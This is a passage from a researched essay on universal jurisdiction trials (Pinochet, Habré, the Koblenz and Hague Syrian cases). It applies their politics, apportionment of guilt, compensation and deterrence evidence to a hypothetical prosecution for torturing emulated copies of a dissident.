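Rothschild could tell from a row of weals what had happened, because doctors know how human bodies respond to a beating, and nobody doubts that a beating hurts. An expert studying the officer's files might be able to show, in far greater detail, that a copy responded to each act just as the dissident's own brain would have. But this would not settle whether software can feel pain, so a good defence lawyer might accept the whole record as genuine and dispute only whether the copies felt anything.

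## Getting governments to let the case proceed

Even if State C's prosecutors had the officer's complete logs and were ready to argue that the copies felt pain, their government might end the case before a court heard the argument. A minister may have to approve an extradition or a charge. In England and Wales, for example, nobody can prosecute torture without the Attorney General's consent. Investigators also need funding, and parliament can change the law while a case is under way. In the earlier cases, the British government released Pinochet, Senegal's government kept Habré from trial for more than a decade, and Germany's government allowed the Koblenz prosecution to proceed.

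### Jack Straw's decisions on Pinochet

Pinochet flew into Heathrow on 22 September 1998 for a private visit, and police arrested him on 16 October, the day they received Spain's request. Hansard (2000), the official record of the British Parliament, contains the account Home Secretary Jack Straw gave MPs after the case ended. Under the Extradition Act 1989, a magistrate could not consider Spain's request until Straw issued an "authority to proceed", and if the magistrate approved it, Straw had to decide whether to send Pinochet to Spain. He described the role as quasi-judicial and said the decisions were "mine alone", not the government's.

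Straw twice allowed the case to go ahead. He issued the first authority in December 1998, a decision the leader of the opposition called "cowardly", and the second on 14 April 1999, after the Lords had thrown out most of the charges. Both times, Pinochet's solicitors had sent Straw information about their client's health, but it described Pinochet as old and frail, not as unfit for trial.

That changed in the autumn, when Pinochet had several strokes. On 14 October 1999, six days after the magistrate approved extradition, the Chilean embassy sent Straw medical reports. Straw appointed three doctors and a neuropsychologist, who examined Pinochet for about six hours on 5 January 2000. According to Straw's letter to the Spanish ambassador, printed in full in the House of Lords volume of Hansard (2000), they found that Pinochet had widespread brain damage, a poor memory for recent events and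 trouble following complex questions. Straw concluded that Pinochet could not have instructed his lawyers. The doctors saw no sign that he was pretending, partly because he still did very well on the tests that reflect a person's original intelligence and education.

Straw had promised to keep the medical report confidential. Belgium and Amnesty International went to court, and on 15 February judges ordered him to show it to the four countries seeking Pinochet's extradition: Spain, Belgium, France and Switzerland. Someone leaked it to the press almost at once. Doctors in three of those countries criticised it, though none had examined Pinochet, and he refused a second examination. The Nation's *Man Straw* raised the possibility that Straw had overstated his doctors' findings.

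A better objection was that Spanish judges could have decided whether Pinochet was fit for trial. Straw himself found that Spain's test for fitness was similar to England's. He replied that English law required him to form his own view, and that there was no point in extraditing a man for a trial that could not reach a verdict.

On 2 March 2000 Straw refused Spain's request and declined to start proceedings on the other three countries' requests. Pinochet's plane took off about ten minutes before Straw began explaining the decision to MPs. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, all four countries decided not to appeal, and the Spanish government said it would respect the decision, although the Spanish judge on the case had asked for another examination.

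Article 7 of the Convention still required Britain to consider trying Pinochet itself. A second ministerial statement in Hansard (2000) records that prosecutors advised the police that no court in England and Wales would allow a trial, "whatever the evidence". So the government could say it had followed the Convention's procedure, and Pinochet went home. Straw told MPs that Pinochet would probably never face trial anywhere. Chilean judges later removed his immunity and charged him, but he died before any trial.

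Straw had received about 70,000 letters and emails, almost all in favour of letting the case continue, but they could do little against a medical finding. A minister in State C could use experts in the same way, without defending torture or disputing the Lords' ruling on immunity. He could ask a panel whether software can suffer, and because philosophers and neuroscientists disagree, he could easily find respectable members who would say no. Pinochet's doctors could at least examine him and compare their results with earlier records. State C's parliament could prevent a minister from doing this by reserving the question of whether software can suffer for the trial court.

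### Senegal under Wade and Sall

Abdoulaye Wade became president of Senegal in April 2000, two months after a judge in Dakar had charged Habré. A year later he said he had told Habré to leave the country. His government faced a harder choice in 2005, when Belgium asked Senegal to extradite Habré. A court in Dakar declined to rule on the request, and the next day Senegal passed the matter to the African Union (Langer and Eason, 2019, *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction*).

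In July 2006 the African Union's heads of state told Senegal to try Habré and instructed the organisation's officials to help. Probably few of those presidents liked courts trying former presidents. But many Africans resented European courts judging African leaders, and Langer and Eason think this resentment pushed the African Union towards a trial in Africa. It probably also made Belgium's extradition request more effective, because Africa would seem to be protecting its dictators if Senegal did nothing, while extraditing Habré would let a former colonial power try him.

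Wade's government changed the law but said it could not begin without money. In 2010 donors agreed to a budget of €8.6 million, and Chad, which Habré had ruled, pledged the largest share. Most trials of this kind are much cheaper. *The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction* (Langer 2011) cites Belgian figures of about €219,000 to €308,000 for each of three trials over the Rwandan genocide, and a reported £3 million for the British investigation and two trials of the Afghan warlord Faryadi Zardad. Habré's case needed a new court, and most of the evidence was in another country.

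The donors' pledge removed one reason for delay, but the ECOWAS court soon created another by ruling that Senegal could not use its ordinary courts. In July 2011 Wade announced that he would send Habré back to Chad, where a court had sentenced him to death in his absence. He reversed the decision within days, after the United Nations objected.

Macky Sall defeated Wade in the presidential election of March 2012 and indicated that he was willing to try Habré before a special tribunal. The International Court of Justice ruled against Senegal on 20 July. Langer and Eason date the agreement on the special court to four days later, and the formal signing followed in August. The ruling can't fully explain the agreement, because Sall had already shown he was willing. The decision was also easier for him than for Wade, since he wasn't responsible for the twelve years of delay, and the money, draft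 plans and African Union's approval were available.

The victims' campaign produced much of the pressure. Their complaint in Brussels led to Belgium's request, which prompted Senegal to involve the African Union. A campaign for the dissident's copies would need similar patience, and might also need a second country willing to try the officer. State C's government could ignore a petition more easily than a formal request from a neighbour whose courts were ready to hear the case.

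### Why Germany prosecuted Syrian officials

Langer explains decisions like these by what politicians stand to gain or lose from a case. They can win support from human rights groups and from voters who care about abuses abroad. But the defendant's government may retaliate, so they prefer what he calls low-cost defendants, whose governments can't or won't do so. He surveyed the cases since Israel tried Adolf Eichmann in 1961 and found that most of the people who had stood trial were Nazis, former Yugoslavs and Rwandans, whose own governments had not defended them.

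Syrians fitted this pattern when the Koblenz trial began. Germany had expelled Syria's ambassador in 2012, and European sanctions meant that German companies had little business there to lose. In 2014 Russia and China had blocked the UN Security Council from referring Syria to the International Criminal Court. Trials in Germany were therefore one of the few practical steps a German government could support.

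The prosecutors were also well prepared, because they had been running a structural investigation of crimes in Syria since 2011. Such an investigation is politically easy to start because it accuses nobody by name. Aboueldahab and Langmack describe the institutions behind it. The federal prosecutor's office leads the work, and the federal police set up a specialised war crimes unit in 2003. Germany's asylum office routinely asks applicants whether they have witnessed, suffered or committed atrocities, and passes relevant answers to the prosecutors. The prosecutor's office also formed a joint investigation team with its counterpart in Paris. The Brussels Times' *European courts expand reach with universal jurisdiction over war crimes, genocide* (2026) reports that specialists from across Europe now meet twice a year to share information.

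Hundreds of thousands of Syrians had moved to Germany by then, including witnesses and a few suspects. Langer and Eason list refugees and specialised units among the likely reasons trials increased worldwide. Ahdab argues in *The Rebirth of Universal Jurisdiction* that the Syrian conflict contributed significantly to the increase. FIDH counted 49 cases in nine countries in 2023 over crimes in Syria and neighbouring parts of Iraq (*UJAR 2024 an uneven expansion of universal jurisdiction*, 2024).

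Even a well-prepared prosecutor's office can be subject to its government. The German federal prosecutor answers to the justice minister, who in 2015 removed the prosecutor during a dispute over an investigation of journalists. When the office declined to investigate Donald Rumsfeld in 2007, critics accused it of protecting Germany's relations with the United States. The office had discretion to decline because Rumsfeld was not in Germany, so its refusal doesn't prove the critics right. But a case against him would have caused the government much more diplomatic trouble than the later case against Anwar R. did.

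State C could copy the German preparations at little expense. It could open a standing investigation into the abuse of digital minds before anyone had accused the officer, invite employees of hosting companies to come forward, and have its asylum officials ask applicants from State A whether they had worked on such systems. The investigation would need computer specialists as well as war crimes investigators, and few police forces have people with both skills.

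### How Belgium and Spain cut back their laws

Belgium passed a broad universal jurisdiction law in 1993 and widened it in 1999. Victims could start a case even if the suspect had never been to Belgium. In 2001 survivors of a massacre in two Palestinian refugee camps in Beirut filed a complaint against Ariel Sharon, then Israel's prime minister. In 2003 Iraqis filed one against former US president George H. W. Bush and other Americans over the 1991 bombing of a shelter in Baghdad. That June, US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the United States would withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels. Belgium repealed the law in August and replaced it with one that required closer ties to Belgium and gave prosecutors much more control.

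Habré's case survived because the investigation had already begun and one of the complainants was Belgian. If all the complainants had been foreigners living abroad, Belgium might never have asked for his extradition or sued Senegal.

Spain cut back its law in two stages. By early 2009 its judges were investigating Israeli officials over Gaza and Chinese officials over Tibet, and had received complaints about American treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Parliament responded that year by requiring a link to Spain, such as a Spanish victim or a suspect on Spanish soil. In November 2013 judges ordered arrest warrants for Jiang Zemin, a former president of China, over Tibet. China protested, and within months Spain passed the much narrower law of 2014. That law allows torture prosecutions only if the suspect is Spanish, or if the victim was Spanish at the time of the torture and the suspect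 is in Spain. If it had been in force in 1998, a Spanish judge probably could not have sought Pinochet's arrest in London for torture.

A digital mind would be in a particularly weak position under such a law. The dissident isn't a citizen of State C, and even if he were, its courts might not accept that his copies inherited his nationality.

Langer found that in five European states, governments with less control over prosecutions had faced cases against defendants whose prosecution would do more diplomatic harm, and had then restricted the law or taken more control. Britain similarly restricted its law after a London court issued an arrest warrant in 2009 for Tzipi Livni, a former Israeli foreign minister, at the request of private complainants. Livni cancelled her visit, and in 2011 Parliament changed the law to require the Director of Public Prosecutions' consent for such warrants.

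Spain's experience also shows that investigating another country's crimes can lead to an investigation of one's own. Spanish judges had investigated Argentina's dictatorship, and an Argentine court later opened an investigation into crimes under Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator until 1975. Langer and Eason suggest that Spain's earlier investigations made the Argentine one look more legitimate. A government considering a law on digital minds will want to know how a similar law in another country could be used against its own officials and companies.

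*Universal Jurisdiction is Not Disappearing* (Langer, 2015) argues that states still use universal jurisdiction but in a different way, although many lawyers took the changes in Belgium and Spain as its end. Some states once acted as "global enforcers", willing to pursue crimes wherever the suspect was, but most now try only to avoid becoming a "safe haven" for suspects already in the country. *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* (2025) argues that states have used the doctrine to serve their own interests, not global justice. In piracy cases, for example, it spared prosecutors from proving the nationality of a ship or its victims when their own country probably had a connection to the crime but couldn't easily show it.

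Universal jurisdiction would suit the abuse of digital minds, because nobody may be able to prove where a copy was running at a given time. A state that suspects some of the abuse happened on its own machines would have a selfish reason to claim it, which may last longer than a generous one.

A law that applies only when the suspect is in the country would be enough for the officer's case, since State C has him in custody. It would also be less likely to provoke a powerful foreign government into demanding its repeal. But it wouldn't let State C's prosecutors seek the arrest of the officer's superiors while they stayed in their own country.

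### Who ends up on trial

Critics say Western courts use universal jurisdiction mainly against people from poorer countries, especially Africans. Smith (2026) supports this in *Coming to a Courtroom Near You* with figures from Langer and Eason's survey. Between 1961 and 2017, 45.9 percent of the defendants in completed trials were African, 26.2 percent European and 18 percent Middle Eastern. In the last ten years of that period, the African share rose to 52.9 percent, or 18 of the 34 defendants.

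Langer and Eason reply that the vast majority of complaints were against people from outside Africa, and that over the whole period most completed trials did not involve Africans. Their strongest point is that most of the African defendants were already citizens or residents of the prosecuting country. For example, many Rwandans fled to Europe after the 1994 genocide, including some of those responsible, so European police had both suspects and witnesses close by.

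Their point about complaints may help the critics. If most complaints name people from elsewhere but about half of the people tried are African, then non-Africans are less likely to be tried once a complaint names them. The cause may be innocent, since an American general named in a complaint in Madrid probably doesn't live there. But Langer's own theory predicts that politics will matter as well. The figures are weak evidence that prosecutors single out Africans, but much better evidence that defendants from countries with little influence are more likely to face trial.

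TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by a Swiss organisation that works with victims and advocates these trials, says that such cases have only rarely reached senior political leaders, members of Western or allied armies, or business people. It compares how countries responded to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Belgium, France and Germany opened standing investigations into crimes in Ukraine but have announced none for Gaza. Canada and Britain did announce such investigations for Gaza. All but one of the individual Gaza cases in the survey began with a complaint from a civil society organisation or relied heavily on one. Türkiye issued warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and 36 other senior officials, but it probably had little to lose because its relations with Israel were already so bad.

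The Ukrainian cases show that political support isn't enough either, because many governments wanted to prosecute Russians but few suspects came within their reach. TRIAL International names Finland and Lithuania as the exceptions. A Finnish court convicted a Russian of war crimes committed in 2014, and Lithuania obtained the extradition of a member of the Russian armed forces.

The survey counts 34 new cases and 23 convictions in 2025, with at least 338 suspects in 20 prosecuting countries. Totals for the cases under way differ, presumably because sources differ on what counts as one case. TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), the web page announcing the survey, gives 86, while FIDH's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), a partner's version of the announcement, gives 91. The full survey mentions more than 160 matters under investigation or before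 the courts. All these figures include some cases in which the suspect or victim came from the prosecuting country, so not all of them involve universal jurisdiction in the strict sense.

Several of the figures fell, although both announcements say they are rising year by year. For 2024, FIDH's *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025) counted 95 cases, 36 new ones and 27 people convicted. The number of prosecuting countries rose from 16 to 20. The number of suspects also rose; Smith gives it as at least 297 in the previous year's review. One year's fall means little when the numbers are this small, and the longer trend is still upward. Langer and Eason counted 34 verdicts between 2008 and 2017, 89 percent more than in the previous ten years.

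An American conviction in 2025 resembles the officer's case more closely than most. Michael Correa, an alleged member of a Gambian death squad, was sentenced to 67 and a half years for torture in The Gambia in 2006. Smith notes that Correa was the first person without American citizenship to be convicted under the US torture law, and that his only connection with the United States was his presence there. Prosecuting him also carried little diplomatic risk, because the dictator he had served lost power in 2017.

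### Who would support a case for digital minds

| What helped earlier cases | The dissident's copies | An AI system with no human original |
|---|---|---|
| A diaspora with witnesses and campaigners | Exiles from State A, if they regard the copies as his | None, though people who had used the system might campaign for it |
| Sympathetic voters | Probably some, especially if he is well known | Fewer, and many would doubt that it feels anything |
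| A weak or friendless defendant state | Unlikely at first, because running emulations will be expensive | Depends on whether a government or a company is responsible |
| A specialised unit | War crimes units exist but would need computer experts | The same |
| Another country asking for the suspect | Only if its law protects copies | Only if its law protects AI systems |
| Money for the investigation | Human rights donors might pay | Donors would probably have to be people already interested in AI welfare |

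The exiles would be the most useful allies, as exiles were in the Syrian and Chadian cases. They could explain how State A's security service works, and some might recognise the officer. But they may care much more about friends in State A's prisons than about copies on a server. TRIAL International found that civil society organisations were involved in at least 70 of more than 150 open cases in 2025. Those organisations already have more human victims than they can help.

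Surveys suggest that many voters would be open to protecting digital minds, but few would make it a priority. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave a 30 percent chance. More people supported welfare protections for such systems than opposed them. But support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and politicians already neglect those when protecting them is expensive.

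*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), a survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, found that in 2023, 38 percent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69 percent supported banning it. People who want a ban might vote for a law that punishes the officer, since they object to anyone running such minds. But they would be unreliable allies, because they might be satisfied if the police deleted the copies.

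Specialists take the possibility more seriously. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts on computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that such systems are possible in principle and a 20 percent chance that one would exist by 2030. Some of the experts study digital minds, and people who think the subject is empty tend not to choose that career, so a minister could fairly ask whether other scientists agree. The experts also expected society to disagree widely about whether digital minds exist and what they are owed.

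The two American surveys asked about AI, and voters might feel differently about a copy of a man whose face and history they know. A campaign could show his photograph, play a recording of his voice and ask his family to speak. This would help the dissident's copies more than an AI system, but only if journalists had heard of him, and most people tortured by security services are not famous.

State A's strength would be a greater problem than public opinion. The first countries able to run a thousand emulated minds will probably be rich, with advanced computer industries and many trading partners. State C's government would have far more to lose by prosecuting the officer than by prosecuting a former Syrian official whose country was under sanctions. It might proceed if its relations with State A were already bad, or if State A's government had fallen. Otherwise its foreign ministry would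 probably advise sending the officer home. As emulation becomes cheaper, weaker governments will acquire it too, and their officers may be the first to face trial even if they were not the first to commit the crime.

A private operator might be easier to prosecute, since a government can disown a criminal businessman more readily than its own intelligence officer. But he could gain protection by becoming important to his country's economy.

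### When State C's own companies run the servers

The government's calculation changes if State B's data centres belong to a company from State C. The investigation of the officer would then extend to his supplier. Detectives would want to know whether anyone at the company understood what the machines were doing, and a manager who did could be charged with complicity. Unlike the copies, the company would have lawyers, employees in several constituencies and regular meetings with ministers.

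Some governments have let prosecutors pursue domestic industries. TRIAL International counts 35 business people or companies among the suspects in its survey. In France, the cement company Lafarge and some of its former executives stood trial in 2025 for financing terrorism in Syria, while an investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity continued. Two oil businessmen, one Swiss and one Swedish, were on trial in Sweden over war crimes in Sudan. French investigators also finished examining business figures accused of complicity in torture in Libya over the sale of surveillance technology. This case is probably the closest parallel to the hosting company, because the product was a computer system and the customer was a foreign security service. By contrast, the French case against clothing companies over the forced labour of Uyghurs in China was dismissed.

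These cases are slow. Lafarge's alleged payments dated from 2014 and earlier, and the Swedish investigation, which began in 2010, took more than ten years to reach a courtroom. They also concerned harm to human beings, so a conviction threatened only companies that had dealt with armed groups or abusive governments. If State C's court held that a copy is a "person", deleting an unprofitable copy might look like homicide, and the ruling could affect every business that stores, edits or deletes emulated minds, including those with no connection to torture.

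An industry that depended on such minds would therefore have a reason to oppose the trial, even if its leaders despised the officer. It might ask for a law like the American ones that exclude AI from legal personhood, but one that also excludes copies. Companies that already treated digital minds well could support the trial, because a prosecution would hurt competitors that didn't. They would support it more readily if the law made clear what they could still do, such as pausing a copy or moving it to another machine.

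A minister who wanted to satisfy both the campaigners and the industry could let the prosecution continue on charges that don't require a court to decide what the copies are. State C could try the officer for torturing the living dissident, if he had used the copies to torment the man, or it could send the officer to State B to face charges of misusing its computers. Prosecutors might accept this as the only trial they could get, and the company could go on hosting emulated minds under the old law.

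## Deciding guilt, punishment and compensation

If State C's government lets the trial go ahead and the judges accept that the copies suffered, the judges must still decide how much of that suffering to blame on the officer. Torture in a prison or on a rented server is the work of many people. The courts in Dakar, Koblenz and The Hague convicted a president, two heads of interrogation and a man who guarded prisoners on a bus.

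### From the president to the man on the bus

| Defendant | Position | How he took part, in law | Defence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hissène Habré | President of Chad | Member of a joint criminal enterprise; superior of the soldiers who committed war crimes | Nothing proved that the security services answered to him | Life |
| Anwar R. (Raslan) | Head of interrogations at Branch 251 | Co-perpetrator | His deputy had taken over his powers, and he had helped prisoners | Life |
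| Eyad A. (al-Gharib) | Took detainees to Branch 251 | Aider and abettor | Duress | Four and a half years |
| Rafiq al Q. | Head of interrogations for a militia in Salamiyah | Tortured people himself and told others to | He was not involved, and the victims and police had conspired against him | 26 years |

Soldiers and agents whom Habré may never have met committed most of the crimes in his case. The prosecutors relied mainly on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine under which everyone who shares a criminal plan and contributes to it is guilty of the crimes that carry it out. According to the Extraordinary African Chambers' *Prononcé et résumé du jugement* (2016), the summary the judges read out in court, the alleged plan was to crush all opposition through torture, killings and disappearances.

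The International Commission of Jurists' *Atrocity conviction of Chad’s ex-dictator Hissène Habré upheld* reports that Habré rejected the court's authority and said nothing throughout the trial. The judges appointed lawyers for him and gave them seven weeks to prepare. The lawyers argued that he had no common plan with anyone, and that he could not have ordered the killings in southern Chad because he was on pilgrimage to Mecca at the time. The judges convicted him, but not of war crimes in the south, because the rebels there weren't organised enough for the fighting to count legally as an armed conflict.

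The trial judges also found that Habré had personally raped a prisoner, Khadija Hassan Zidane. In April 2017 the appeal judges overturned this finding because the indictment had not included the charge, not because they disbelieved her, and they upheld his life sentence. He died in August 2021, after eight years in custody.

Carlson (2017), in *Joint Criminal Enterprise before the Chambres Africaines Extraordinaires*, explains why many lawyers distrust the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise. Judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed it, although the tribunal's statute never mentions it. People there joked that its initials stood for "just convict everybody". One defendant, Miroslav Kvočka, served for 17 days at a prison camp, committed no violence and several times stopped it. The trial judges still convicted him as a co-perpetrator because he knew how bad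 conditions were and could have done more to improve them.

The Koblenz judges relied on co-perpetration, an older idea in German law that makes each person who jointly commits a crime fully guilty of it. Anwar R. could therefore be guilty without hitting anyone or ordering a particular beating. *BGH 3 StR 454/22* (2024), the ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on his appeal, describes him as the superior of the prison director and five to ten interrogators. He let them choose their methods, visited the prison regularly and heard about the deaths. He wanted the torture because it produced statements, and he accepted the deaths as its inevitable result.

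He claimed he had lost his powers in June 2011. The judges found it incomprehensible that the government would have kept a man it distrusted in such a post. According to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, they also noted that around August 2012 he had secured a man's release from a checkpoint with one phone call.

Life imprisonment is mandatory for murder in Germany, but Anwar R. can apply for parole after 15 years. The judges could have made a longer wait likely by finding a "particular severity of guilt". They did not, because he had not used violence himself, had helped some detainees, and had partly confessed and shown some remorse. They thought he was an opportunist who wanted the privileges of his job.

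His appeal changed little. In March 2024 the Federal Court replaced his conviction for rape with one for severe sexual coercion, because under the law at the time only the person who performed the act could commit rape, and he had not been in the room. It made smaller changes to the other sexual offences and left the life sentence in place. It also ruled that functional immunity doesn't protect any official, whatever their rank, from trial for crimes against humanity. For German courts, this settled the doubt left by the Afghan lieutenant's case.

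Eyad A. had much less power. In September or October 2011 he helped chase and arrest demonstrators in the town of Duma, and guarded one of the buses that took them to Branch 251. The judges could not establish that he had beaten anyone. But he had worked at the branch, and he told police that people in its cafeteria could hear the screams, so he knew that prisoners were tortured there.

His lawyers said that he had acted under duress. According to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *Inside the Raslan Trial #28*, the judges answered that, with about 250 men from his unit present, he could have slipped away or faked a sprained ankle. That would have been riskier than it sounds, since the judges also accepted that disobedience could bring draconian punishment. But he had never said that he wanted to leave, and he had chosen to return to operations from a desk job.

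Torture as a crime against humanity normally carries at least five years in Germany. Because Eyad A. had only aided the torture, and had given the police information they used against Anwar R., the judges could choose any term between six months and eleven years and three months. Prosecutors had asked for five and a half years, and his lawyers for an acquittal or, failing that, two years on parole. The Federal Court rejected his appeal on 20 April 2022, and his conviction became final (Bundesgerichtshof, *Verurteilung wegen Beihilfe zur Folter durch syrischen Geheimdienst bestätigt*, 2022).

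### 4,000 cases of torture and 27 murders

Only about twenty former prisoners of Branch 251 were co-plaintiffs in the final judgment, but the judges convicted Anwar R. of torturing 4,000 people. They could do this because they found that the conditions in the prison were themselves torture. Prisoners slept in shifts, went hungry, struggled to breathe and heard screams day and night. Anyone held there was therefore a victim, and the judges needed only to estimate how many people that was. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre sets out their calculation:

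1. Anwar R. admitted that the prison had room for 200 people and never held fewer than 1,000 during the protests.
2. The charges covered about 16 months.
3. Most of the witnesses had been there for around three weeks, but the judges assumed an average stay of two months, which gives a lower total.
4. If 1,000 places changed hands every two months for 16 months, 8,000 people passed through.
5. The judges halved this to be safe, which left 4,000.

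With an average stay of three weeks, the same method gives more than 23,000. The estimate is therefore very favourable to the defendant, though the final halving looks arbitrary. The halving produced exactly the number in the indictment, and the judges may have chosen it for that reason. Anwar R. was guilty of a single crime against humanity, which included all 4,000 cases.

The judges could not estimate murders in the same way, because for each one they had to establish that someone had died at the branch, during the period of the charges, from mistreatment there. They accepted 27 of the 58 deaths in the indictment. They counted overlapping sightings only once and left out prisoners with gunshot wounds, who might have been shot before they arrived. They also left out two bodies that a witness had described to French police, because he broke off his interview with German police and did not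 come to court. One man had learned on Facebook that his brother had died at the branch, but the judges could not establish even that the brother was dead.

The gap between 58 and 27 is largely due to the difficulty of proving a death in a secret prison. The judges did not find that the other 31 people survived.

### The Hague, June 2026

On 15 June 2026 a Dutch court sentenced Rafiq al Q., a former court clerk who had joined a militia loyal to Assad, to 26 years in prison. The Hague District Court's *Interrogator for Syrian Assad regime sentenced to 26 years' imprisonment* (2026) explains that he beat prisoners in three detention centres, hung them upside down and gave them electric shocks, or told others to do so. He also raped one of them. The judges convicted him of 19 crimes against eight people. The indictment contained 24 charges, according to the Syrian Center for Legal Studies and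 Research (2026).

The judges acquitted him of torturing and sexually abusing a ninth person because they could not establish that he had been the interrogator. Guards had often blindfolded the prisoners, so identification was likely to be difficult. The judges accepted the charge of "other forms of sexual violence" for two victims but rejected it for three. No Dutch court had previously tried that charge as a crime against humanity.

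The ninth person's case might have ended differently in Koblenz. Anwar R. was responsible for the whole prison, so prosecutors didn't have to prove who had held the cable. When they accuse a man of torturing people himself, they have to connect him with each victim.

Prosecutors had asked for 30 years, the longest fixed term in Dutch law. Rafiq al Q. had insulted and ridiculed the victims in court, and the judges counted this against him. TRIAL International's *Name withheld* (2026) listed the case as on appeal four days after the verdict.

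The victims received no compensation. The Hague District Court held that it could not rule on their claims because customary international law gave the defendant immunity from them, although this did not stop the court from imprisoning him. The House of Lords had similarly distinguished criminal trials from claims for damages in the Saudi case. But three weeks after the Hague ruling, the court in Vienna ordered its two Syrian defendants, who had also worked for the state, to pay their victims, so European courts do not all treat such claims alike.

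### What Habré's victims have been paid

The appeal judges in Dakar ordered Habré to pay about 82 billion CFA francs. Human Rights Watch (2018) gives the number of named beneficiaries as 7,396, and adds that another 3,489 people who had not sufficiently proved their identity could apply later. The judges set three rates, which the International Commission of Jurists lists:

- 20 million francs for a survivor of rape or sexual slavery
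- 15 million for a survivor of torture and arbitrary detention
- 10 million for the family of someone killed

The judges left the African Union to find the money through a trust fund that would trace Habré's assets and ask for donations. In May 2026 the fund had still not begun work, according to Human Rights Watch and the International Commission of Jurists.

Chad's government made the only large payment. From February 2024 it gave about 10,800 people 925,000 francs each, about €15 million in total, as *Former Chad dictator victims get first state compensation* reports. The money also counted towards a Chadian court's separate 2015 award of 75 billion francs against Habré's agents. A torture survivor who was due 15 million francs from the Dakar award alone had received about 6 percent of that sum. Everyone got the same amount, whatever they had suffered, and many victims had already died.

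A victim of the officer could face similar trouble. A court can order a large sum, but an intelligence officer on a government salary won't have it, and State A is unlikely to pay on his behalf. Victims of the private operator have a better chance of compensation because a court could seize his business and servers. He also can't claim the immunity that defeated the victims in The Hague.

### Do trials reduce torture?

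*The Impact of Human Rights Trials in Latin America* (Kathryn Sikkink and Carrie Booth Walling, 2007) compares scores for how badly governments treated people before and after their countries began holding trials. The scores improved in 11 of the 14 countries that had held trials in at least two years. The comparison can't show that the trials caused the improvement, because most of these countries were also becoming more democratic.

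Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink (2010) tried to deal with this in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*. They followed 100 countries that had recently changed their form of government, ended a civil war or become independent. They measured repression each year with a score that combined torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, and controlled for democracy, wealth, war and other likely causes. Countries with prosecutions had less repression than similar countries without them, and countries whose neighbours prosecuted also had less repression. If the second result is right, trials of one country's torturers may influence other governments.

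Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter (2010) reached a different conclusion in *The Justice Balance*, using their own dataset of trials, amnesties and truth commissions. They found that trials alone had no clear effect. Human rights improved where countries had combined trials with amnesties, perhaps because the amnesties kept the army from rebelling while a few people went to prison. Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri (2003) had argued in *Trials and Errors* that trials do little good, and may provoke more violence, where the courts are weak and the people threatened with prosecution are still armed.

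Critics' main objection to the favourable results is selection bias. A government that can put its own generals on trial probably already controls them, in which case torture would have fallen anyway. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but nobody has a good measure of how much a government fears its army.

The scores are imperfect too. Researchers derive them from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argues in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014) that those reports have become stricter. If he is right, a country can stop torturing people and keep the same score. Trials also bring old and new abuses to light, so the scores may hide some of the trials' benefit.

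In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley studied torture separately from other abuses. Local researchers examined 16 countries over 30 years. Police practices in the first hours of detention had the strongest connection with less torture: telling the family, letting the prisoner see a lawyer and avoiding secret places of detention. Prosecuting torturers had the second-strongest connection. Complaints procedures made no measurable difference.

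All these studies mainly cover trials in the country where the abuse happened. Foreign courts try fewer people, usually after they have left the job. Torture continued in Syrian prisons after the Koblenz verdicts, until Assad fell in December 2024. Anwar R. and Eyad A. had both deserted, so an officer still working in Damascus could reasonably have concluded that staying was safer.

Chile offers the best evidence that these prosecutions can have an effect abroad. Pinochet returned in March 2000, and within days a judge in Santiago, Juan Guzmán, asked the courts to remove his immunity as a senator. The Supreme Court agreed that August. His lawyers stopped the first case by arguing that he had dementia, but after Pinochet gave a lucid television interview, Guzmán declared him fit for trial and charged him again in 2004. That year an official commission recognised more than 27,000 victims of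 political imprisonment and torture. Chilean courts have since convicted hundreds of former agents.

Naomi Roht-Arriaza (2005), in *The Pinochet Effect*, gives the London arrest much of the credit for encouraging Chilean victims and judges. Cath Collins (2010), in *Post-Transitional Justice*, puts more weight on lawyers and judges inside Chile. The dates partly support Collins, since Guzmán opened his investigation in January 1998, nine months before the arrest. The arrest probably sped up something that had already begun.

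It is harder to say that the prosecutions reduced torture in Chile, because the worst of it had ended with the dictatorship in 1990. UN investigators documented more than 100 cases of torture and ill-treatment by police and soldiers during large protests in 2019. Twenty years of prosecuting elderly defendants had not prevented these abuses, though nobody knows how many cases there would have been otherwise.

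The evidence as a whole suggests that regular prosecutions at home reduce abuse somewhat, but the evidence that an occasional foreign trial does so is much weaker. The officer can torture copies without leaving his desk, and he knows that hardly anyone outside can see him do it, so he has less to fear than a prison guard. If Carver and Handley's results carry over to digital minds, State B would do more good by requiring hosting companies to record who runs an emulated mind, and letting inspectors speak to it, than State C would by threatening longer sentences.

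### The officer, the engineer, the company and the program

No court has divided blame for an offence against a digital mind, so what follows extends the human cases by analogy.

The officer who types the commands is in the same position as Rafiq al Q., and it makes no difference that he never touches anyone. His best defence is that he thought the copies felt nothing. German law often treats a person as acting intentionally if he thought a result possible and accepted it, and the judges applied this rule to the deaths at Branch 251. Under that rule, an officer who knew that experts disagreed about digital pain and went ahead anyway could be guilty. If he was certain that the copies felt nothing, he did not intend to cause suffering, and the judges would have to acquit him of torture.

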